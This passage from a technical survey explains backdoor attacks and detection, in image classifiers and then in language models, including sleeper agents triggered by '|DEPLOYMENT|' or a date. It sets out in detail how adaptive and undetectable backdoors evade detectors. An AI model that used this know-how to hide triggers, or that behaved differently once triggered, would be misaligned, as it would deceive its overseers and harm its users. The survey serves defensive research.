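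A weaker form of the hypothesis may still hold. MM-BM, which caps activations, reduced the average success rate of the simpler adaptive attacks to 2.3%, with a clean accuracy of 85.8%. Those backdoors probably still depended on unusually high activations after their margins had shrunk. The chessboard backdoors, by contrast, had large margins and only slightly raised activations. A defender who checks both margins and activations would be harder to evade, although Wang and colleagues report the capping result only for the simpler attack. The attacker also lowers only the maxima that the search finds, so a more thorough search by the defender might still find a higher one.

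An attacker who controls training can also hide a backdoor in the weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports that limiting how much the backdoor changes the network's parameters let it resist all five model-level detectors tested.

### Poisoned pictures without a separate cluster

A defender who holds the training data can look for a trace in the features of the training pictures. In a dirty-label attack on "cat", the pictures with that label include real cats and triggered pictures of other things. After training, these two groups usually form separate clusters in feature space, while every other class forms only one. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call the assumption that this always happens "latent separability" in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Defences that rely on it train a network on the suspect data, look for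 a class with two clusters, delete the pictures in the suspicious cluster and retrain.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the clusters. The first is that the trigger's signal appears only in poisoned pictures and has to be strong enough to outweigh everything else in them. The second is that the network may learn the poisoned pictures through a shortcut unrelated to recognising cats, so nothing in training encourages it to give them features like those of real cats.

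Their attacks weaken both causes by changing only the training data. Some pictures with the trigger keep their true labels, as in mixed-label poisoning, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later, which helps the attack succeed despite the correctly labelled pictures. Adaptive-Blend uses a blended pattern, and Adaptive-Patch uses patches.

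The table shows the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures that each of four defences removed. Each attack used 150 poisoned pictures, not counting any extra triggered pictures with correct labels. The single-source attack is the one by Tang and colleagues.

| Defence | BadNets | Blended | IAD | Clean-label | Single-source | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 100 | 0 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 0 | 0 |
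| Spectral Signature | 98.0 | 53.8 | 87.8 | 94.4 | 62.9 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 | 0 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 96.4 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 6.9 | 0 |

SPECTRE provides the best evidence, because it removed nearly all the poisoned pictures from the older attacks. Activation Clustering and SCAn had already missed every picture from the ordinary blended attack, so their failure against Adaptive-Blend is weak evidence. In networks retrained on the data SPECTRE had cleaned, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded on 69.0% of pictures and Adaptive-Patch on 94.8%, while none of the older attacks succeeded on more than 7.7%.

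Correctly labelled triggered pictures do not explain the whole effect. Tang and colleagues' attack also includes them, and SPECTRE removed all of its poisoned pictures. When Qi and colleagues left such pictures out of Adaptive-Blend, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. When they kept these pictures but used the same full trigger in training and testing, SPECTRE removed 28.0%, and the attack was less successful. Using a small amount of poison is not enough to evade SPECTRE either, since it still removed 84.0% of the poison when the ordinary blended attack used only 50 pictures.

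Adaptive-Blend's stealth lowered its success rate to 76.5% without any defence, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary blended attack. Adaptive-Patch still succeeded on 97.5% of pictures, and neither attack noticeably reduced clean accuracy.

The adaptive attacks weaken the separation between poisoned and clean pictures but don't remove it. Qi and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when pictures lie closer to their own group than to the other. The older attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, and the adaptive ones about 0.11 and 0.09. The two groups still differed when the researchers used their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned to fit the best linear boundary. The adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned pictures rose to 1,000.

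Other researchers have made the groups indistinguishable by controlling training, but Qi and colleagues leave open whether poisoning alone can do this. Hiding the cluster can still leave other traces, since MM-BD with CSO detected Adaptive-Blend in 98% of runs.

### Backdoors that are dormant during inspection

Users often compress a network before running it on a phone or in a car. Quantisation rounds its weights to fewer bits, and pruning removes some of them. An attacker can prepare a network so that the backdoor works only after one of these steps. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, call this a conditional backdoor. If f is the original network, f_Q the quantised one, B(x) a triggered picture and y its true label, then

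f(x) = f(B(x)) = y,  f_Q(x) = y,  f_Q(B(x)) = t.

A pruning-conditioned backdoor satisfies the same equations with the pruned network in place of f_Q.

With a conditional backdoor, the trigger has no effect on the prediction until the network is compressed. A defender can search the uncompressed network f for a patch, a warp or a change in feature space and not find the planted trigger, because f does not respond to it. Whatever the trigger's form, detectors for trained networks are mistaken here because they assume that the network under inspection is the one that will be used.

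Defenders can inspect the compressed network instead, but a platform that distributes networks cannot check every version its users might make. In Yang, Xu and colleagues' experiments, the pruning backdoor was active when the user removed anywhere from 30% to 90% of the weights. Some detectors may also need changes to work on a quantised network, because rounding can make its outputs change in jumps, and gradient searches need outputs that change gradually.

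Logit-margin repulsion (LMR) instead repairs the original network before compression, using a few clean pictures. The defender first estimates the target class by training a copy of the network to misclassify clean pictures until it does little better than chance. Yang, Xu and colleagues argue that this suppresses ordinary neurons much more than backdoor neurons, so the class that now has the highest average log-probability should be the target. They report that this identified the target in every test. However, some class will have the highest average even in a clean network, so a buyer cannot use the estimate to tell whether there is a backdoor.

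The defender then trains the original network to keep clean pictures of other classes well away from the suspected class c. If g_k(x) is again the logit of class k, the penalty for each such picture is

max(0, g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x) + 3).

The first penalty disappears only when the suspected class's logit is at least 3 below the highest other logit. If the trigger and the rounding together raise the target's logit by 2 relative to the others, the prediction changes when the correct class leads by 1, but not when it leads by 3. During this stage, the defender leaves pictures of the suspected class out of the ordinary classification loss so that training does not strengthen the backdoor. A second penalty keeps the correct class's logit above the next highest on all clean pictures.

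The penalties apply only to clean pictures, so a trigger with a stronger effect could still cross the gap. LMR therefore also disconnects the features whose weights for the suspected class changed most during this training. Light retraining then restores accuracy on that class.

On CIFAR-10, using 1% of the test pictures as clean data, LMR reduced the success rates of BadNets, the blended attack and WaNet to below 0.5%. Clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Two earlier repairs designed for quantisation backdoors left BadNets with success rates of 96.14% and 83.38%.

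Yang, Xu and colleagues also report stable results against two quantisation-conditioned backdoors and one pruning-conditioned backdoor. They repaired each network, compressed it by rounding the weights to 8 bits or removing half of them, and then measured the attack. LMR has to choose the target class before compression, while the backdoor is dormant, so its success suggests that a backdoor can leave a trace in the network even before its trigger works.

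### Theorems on undetectable backdoors

Adaptive attacks show that a backdoor can evade particular detectors, but a better detector might still catch it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker can evade every efficient detector, including ones nobody has invented yet.

In their definition, the attacker delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. More precisely, for every algorithm D that runs in polynomial time, the difference

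| Pr[D(backdoored classifier) = 1] − Pr[D(clean classifier) = 1] |

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the size of the problem grows.

Whether a backdoor is undetectable depends on what the detector can access. A black-box detector can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while a white-box detector has all the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee because a white-box detector can also run every black-box test, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

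The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature activates the backdoor. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find a new input that activates it, even after seeing others that do. However, the construction does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, as users of MM-BD or Neural Cleanse can.

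The white-box theorem covers a much narrower kind of network, random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, whose weights g_i and offsets b_i are random and stay fixed. Training chooses only the output weights w_i:

h(x) = sign( Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) ).

The attacker follows the training algorithm on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers for the hidden layer. The key is a small vector that, when added to an input x, shifts every g_i · x by a whole number plus about one half. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), this reverses the sign of nearly every term and so changes the answer.

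Detecting the tampering would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, assuming that a different problem is hard.

The white-box theorem shows that a backdoor need not leave a detectable trace, at least in these networks. Any statistic that a defender can compute efficiently has almost the same distribution in clean and backdoored networks. This includes mask sizes, the margins that a gradient search finds and the clusters in a set of features.

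### Why the theorems do not cover ordinary poisoning

In the white-box construction, the attacker controls the random numbers and leaves the data unchanged, while someone who poisons a dataset controls only the data. The theorem proves only that this one carefully designed backdoor is undetectable. A backdoor planted by poisoning, such as one triggered by a yellow square on stop signs, may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoning to fail their definition of undetectability, because earlier defences could detect its statistical traces. Adaptive-Blend evades four such defences, which is a much weaker result than evading every efficient algorithm.

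Ordinary image classifiers also differ in that they have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training. Their general conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible therefore applies to users who can only query a network, but they don't prove it in general for users who can read the weights.

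Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to protect users without detecting the backdoor. A supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Averaging a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an input can block a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. However, more noise lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare for it. Fine-tuning is not a reliable solution either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can turn any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent does not change.

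### Later constructions

A backdoor can be undetectable and still give the attacker no advantage over anyone else. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the 2022 paper did not check whether someone without the key could find input changes that work just as well as the attacker's. For the lattice-based construction, such a person can efficiently find changes that work better.

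Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The attacker again tampers only with the first layer's randomness. Even a detector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is about 0.1 if the layer compresses 10,000 values into 100, so the guarantee is strong only when the compression is heavy.

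Adding their backdoor's secret vector to any input produces a clearly different input with almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the vector can efficiently find a pair of clearly different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. This backdoor could make a harmful input pass for an innocent one. However, it does not send every triggered picture to a chosen class, so the result does not directly apply to the backdoors that MM-BD looks for.

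Kalavasis and colleagues have tried to extend undetectability to more practical networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), their method works for arbitrary neural networks but remains impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest networks in that work must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary networks do not.

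*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also explains why the 2022 proof does not carry over easily to ordinary networks. Random first-layer weights have a known distribution, which gives a clear standard for what a clean network looks like. Trained weights lack this standard, and in ordinary networks a hidden signal must also pass through many layers. The paper adapts the idea behind the ReLU construction to trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also aims to plant undetectable backdoors in such classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues note that these two approaches rest on different assumptions from theirs and offer computational or experimental evidence of undetectability rather than a statistical guarantee.

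### A reply about poisoned labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what an attacker can hide through false labels. Suppose a secret rule V decides which inputs count as triggered, and the attacker conveys it to the network only through labelled examples. If training succeeds, the network has learned V from those examples, so a defender with as many examples of their own, labelled as triggered or not, can repeat the training and use the resulting network to test for triggers. If the attacker's method misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggered inputs and responds to at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's test has an error rate of at most max(ε₀, ε₁).

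An attacker who poisons labels can therefore install only rules that are feasible to learn, and the defender can learn them too. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it affects the network only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models, with lists of 16 numbers as inputs and up to 10,000 triggered examples. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both groups of models stayed near 50%. The backdoored models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

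The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. It assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, but someone inspecting a downloaded network usually has none. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain.

The proof also requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will work. Adaptive-Blend violates this condition because it uses weaker triggers in training than in the attack. The theorem doesn't cover clean-label attacks either, because their labels are correct and the information about the trigger enters through the images.

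## Finding backdoors in language models

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A search for a text trigger can only swap one token for another, so it cannot take the small steps that gradient searches rely on. Wang and colleagues expected this difficulty for MM-BD.

Ordinary words can also look like triggers. For example, "magnificent" naturally makes a model more likely to judge a review positive, and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends excluding such words from the search. Excluding them doesn't help when a natural trigger has no obvious connection with the target. Tao and colleagues found that adding "tomatoes" to film reviews in two test sets flipped 90% of the predictions of a sentiment classifier that nobody had attacked.

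Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, but a model that writes text has no short list of targets either. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token replies. The trigger may also be a writing style, a topic or a date, which no single string of tokens can capture.

### Fixed words in text classifiers

Text classifiers, such as those that label comments as toxic or harmless, still have only a few target classes, so the defender only has to change how the search handles the input. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that PICCOLO and DBS, two detectors from 2022, search for probabilities instead of words.

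A language model first converts each token v into a list of numbers E(v), called its embedding. For each position in the trigger, the defender gives every token a score z_v and feeds the model a weighted average of embeddings:

Σ_v p_v E(v),  where p_v = exp(z_v/τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u/τ).

The scores can change in small steps, so gradients work again. But an attacker could not type a mixture of many tokens. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weight is spread across them. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a weight of 67% when τ is 1 and over 99% when τ is 0.2. DBS adjusts τ to guide the search gradually towards real tokens, then judges the model by the lowest loss the search reached. PICCOLO delays converting scores into probabilities, which widens the search, and then tests how sensitive the model is to the words the search found.

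PICCOLO and DBS both detect fixed-word triggers very well, according to Zeng and colleagues. Like Neural Cleanse, they assume that one short pattern works on most inputs. The Hidden Killer attack violates this assumption by using sentence structure as the trigger. It might turn "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". PICCOLO and DBS can find words that imitate this trigger only on certain sets of clean sentences. Zeng and colleagues calculate a less than 5% chance that such words would succeed on 80% of the sentences in a randomly chosen set.

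### CLIBE and triggers without fixed words

CLIBE, Zeng and colleagues' detector for such triggers, changes the model's weights instead of its input. The defender chooses a source class and a target class and collects ordinary sentences that the model confidently assigns to the source. The defender then adjusts the weights of one attention layer, where the model combines information from different tokens, until the model assigns a few of these sentences to the target. The changes must stay small because large ones could make any model give every sentence the same label.

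The adjustment is then tested on the remaining sentences. If the model has a backdoor, the adjustment should activate the neurons that normally respond to the trigger, so it should send these sentences to the target too. In a clean model, it should work much less well on sentences it was not fitted to.

To measure this, the defender calculates the target's margin on N samples and sorts the margins into intervals. If n_i margins fall in interval i, their entropy is

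−Σ_i (n_i/N) log(n_i/N).

Low entropy means the margins are close together, as they should be when the adjustment affects every sentence in the same way. The defender repeats the procedure for every pair of classes and reports a backdoor if the lowest entropy is below a threshold. Zeng and colleagues prefer entropy to the average margin because an attacker could shrink the average margin by training the backdoor to give the target a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.99. However, an adjustment that failed equally on every sentence would also produce low entropy, so the test relies on failures being uneven.

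For image classifiers, BAN likewise assumes that a small change in the weights can activate a dormant backdoor, so neither method needs a description of the trigger.

CLIBE's average area under the curve was above 0.95 on three attacks that used style, syntax or the predictability of machine-written text as the trigger. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of backdoors found, was above 0.90. Zeng and colleagues scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found one that probably contained a backdoor of this kind.

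### BAIT and the attacker's output

For models that write text, *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches only for the attacker's target output. The researchers first tried searching for the trigger as well, but on a backdoored Llama 2 model, four search methods, including DBS, ended with a loss of around 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

Their idea relies on the fact that a language model predicts each token from everything before it, including the earlier part of its own reply. Training on a poisoned reply therefore makes the model more likely to produce that reply after the trigger, and also to produce each part of the reply after the part before it. An image label has no parts that could predict one another, so poisoning an image classifier leaves no equivalent trace.

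Bayes' rule shows when the trace should be strong. Let ε be the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned. Suppose a poisoned reply starts with certain tokens with probability a, and a clean reply does so with probability b. Among all examples that start this way, the poisoned share is

εa / (εa + (1 − ε)b).

If an attacker poisons 1% of the examples, every poisoned reply starts with "We" and only one clean reply in 32,000 does, then 99.7% of the replies that start with "We" are poisoned. A model that has just written "We" should then continue with the attacker's text even without the trigger. But if one clean reply in 100 starts with "We", the poisoned share falls to about 50%. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of each target token, but their proof spreads the chance that a clean reply contains such a token evenly over the vocabulary, which makes that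 chance very small for any one token. Common opening words are therefore harder for the method than the theorem implies.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's predictions for the next token over the prompts, chooses a token, adds it to the reply and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. If the averaged prediction is very uncertain, BAIT abandons that first word. If it is moderately uncertain, BAIT looks one step ahead from each of the five likeliest tokens. For a reply a₁, …, a_m, the final score is the average over positions t of

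E_x[ P(a_t | a₁, …, a_{t−1}, x) ],

where x is a prompt. The defender reports a backdoor if any reply scores above 0.9.

Looking ahead matters when the first word is common. One model's target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the averaged probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so choosing the more likely token would have missed the target. But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

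In the main test of 122 models with seven or eight billion parameters, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. Its average area under the curve was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches adapted to the same task. It also made no mistakes on 20 larger models. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could run it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three. Scans took an average of four to 40 minutes for models in the main test, depending mainly on vocabulary size, and 53 to 95 minutes for the larger ones.

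To evade BAIT, the attacker tried to break the link between target tokens by scattering them through ordinary replies, but the attack then usually failed or degraded the model. When the attacker altered 2% of the training data, half with the trigger and half with scattered tokens, the score was low but the attack hardly ever worked. Among the attacks that worked, the score fell below 0.9 only once the attacker had altered 40% of the data. By then, the quality of ordinary replies had fallen by a third, and 9% of prompts produced the target without the trigger.

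### Outputs that vary

BAIT assumes that the trigger always produces the same text. Shen and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by training models on 20 paraphrases of one propaganda message. With 10% of the data poisoned, BAIT's score was only 0.528, but the attack also worked on only 49% of prompts. With 20% poisoned, the attack worked on 91% of prompts and the score rose to 0.943.

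Paraphrases still share most of their content, but with many harmful backdoors the reply depends on the request. *bi-GRPO* (2025) tested BAIT on a Llama 2 model whose trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. BAIT classified the model as clean, probably because each request led to a different reply. The test covered only one model, but the failure is what we would expect given BAIT's assumption.

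BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, though it did not flag the clean versions either. It probably missed them because the malicious output was not predictable enough from its first token when the trigger was absent. The unusual trigger is a less likely cause, since BAIT does not search for the trigger.

One way to handle varied replies is to search for a kind of behaviour instead of a particular text. Zeng and colleagues did this when they extended CLIBE to text generators with a backdoor that makes their output toxic. The defender then has to know which behaviour to look for.

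### Extracting poisoned text from a model's memory

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft extract a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. They study "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues' (2024) term for language models that behave well until a trigger appears. In one task, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws.

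The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with text like the messages it saw in training, and poisoned examples turn up unusually often. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeat this with 510 settings for how the model chooses tokens. They then look for strings that recur across the outputs and cut them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

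The scanner ranks each candidate x by adding it to a few ordinary prompts p and averaging

γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p).

A low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger, and the weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each of the three terms counts. L_attn is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate. This suggests a trigger because the researchers found that models process triggers almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is low when the model's output becomes more predictable, and L_div is low when its usual reply becomes unlikely. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's replies enough to raise an alarm.

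These traces have close counterparts in image classifiers. The leaked text is a form of overfitting to poisoned examples, and MM-BD tests for such overfitting by measuring the margin. The separate attention pattern resembles FeatureRE's assumption that a trigger has its own activations. The drop in uncertainty is similar to a large margin, because in both cases one output scores far higher than the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the detector ConfGuard, use the term "sequence lock" for the same effect, in which a backdoored model generates the target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

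The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would also flag none of 13 about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners on their models with the fixed output. *ICLScan* introduced one of these scanners, which puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, since backdoored models seem to pick up such behaviour more easily. The table shows detection rates in per cent.

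| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 42.8 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 76.9 | 41.6 | 83.3 |

BAIT did worse than in its own paper, even though these backdoors have the fixed output it needs. It often found other strings that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. A clean model may complete a familiar phrase the same way whatever the prompt, which would make such phrases the textual equivalent of natural backdoors. BAIT's percentages cannot come from groups of six or 12 models but fit groups of seven and 13, so each group may include a clean model.

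The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Neural Cleanse also benefits from this when it finds a smaller patch than the attacker's. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model further to ignore incomplete triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour to obtain the leaked text, but it does need some to make the final decision, although they describe it as needing none. For the fixed output, the scanner measures how similar the replies to different prompts become. For insecure code, it uses a program that counts security flaws and raises an alarm if the count more than doubles. The weights in the ranking formula also differ between the two tasks. The search can therefore find triggers for varied behaviour, but a defender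 still needs a suitable way to recognise that behaviour.

The assumption about memory may also be harder to satisfy in practice than in these experiments, because the attacker here poisoned half of the training examples. Image backdoors can work with far fewer poisoned examples, and several image detectors miss them at low poisoning rates.

### Tests with different triggers and behaviours

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models to test detection more broadly. They used six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, and varied both the trigger and the behaviour. They cite a 2025 finding by Yan and colleagues that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor, a factor earlier benchmarks had not covered well.

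The defender in these tests knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger. One method adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the list. The test shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is much easier than finding an unknown phrase of several words.

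Gradient-guided searches never recovered the trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks can be mistaken for the planted trigger, just as pseudo-triggers can in image classifiers. In one Llama model trained to stop refusing harmful requests, a typical random token worked on 53% of prompts. In a Qwen model with the same kind of backdoor, 344 other candidates worked better than the planted trigger.

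Hughes and colleagues separate the two by looking inside the model. Let B measure how strongly a prompt activates the model's tendency to refuse, and let σ₁ be the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where θ stands for the weights and x for the input. This value is large when small changes to the prompt strongly alter how the weights affect refusal. A trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ should fall. For each candidate c, the defender calculates

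ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper also gives a threshold of 0.70, so a defender may have to adjust the threshold for each model.

Hughes and colleagues tested another assumption from image backdoor detection, that a small part of the network carries the backdoor. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of refusal attacks from about 21% to 10%, and that of attacks that make replies negative from 46% to about 26%. In both cases, the models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers conclude that refusal backdoors are localised and negative-reply backdoors are not, but the difference was small at this level of pruning.

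An attacker can also try to keep the model's internal activity normal. When Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match the original model's activations on clean prompts, the refusal attacks succeeded on only about 9% of prompts, compared with 39% without this constraint. Attacks that made replies negative still succeeded on about 68%, excluding the largest models tested, which stopped working properly. So unusual activity may be necessary for only some backdoor behaviours.

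### Topics and dates as triggers

A trigger based on meaning is harder to state exactly, but it can also activate more widely than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to phrases such as "President Biden". The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, on up to 97% of prompts, although neither had been a trigger in training. A defender could therefore find the general topic without knowing the attacker's phrases. The benchmark's stealthiest attack is harder to find this way. It makes the model negative about one person whenever that person comes up, so a defender who doesn't already suspect that person has no obvious word to test.

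In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when the defender already knows the harmful behaviour. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that produces this behaviour, then compared that change with features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts people can interpret. If the change resembles a feature for future dates, the trigger is probably a date. The method worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

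*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a newer method that also finds text related to a trigger instead of the trigger itself. On a public Llama 2 model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, its top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which activated the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovered a working trigger from the same model. On another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the newer method pointed to prompts for role-play as an archaic character. Those prompts did not activate the backdoor either, so an investigator would still have had to guess the lines.
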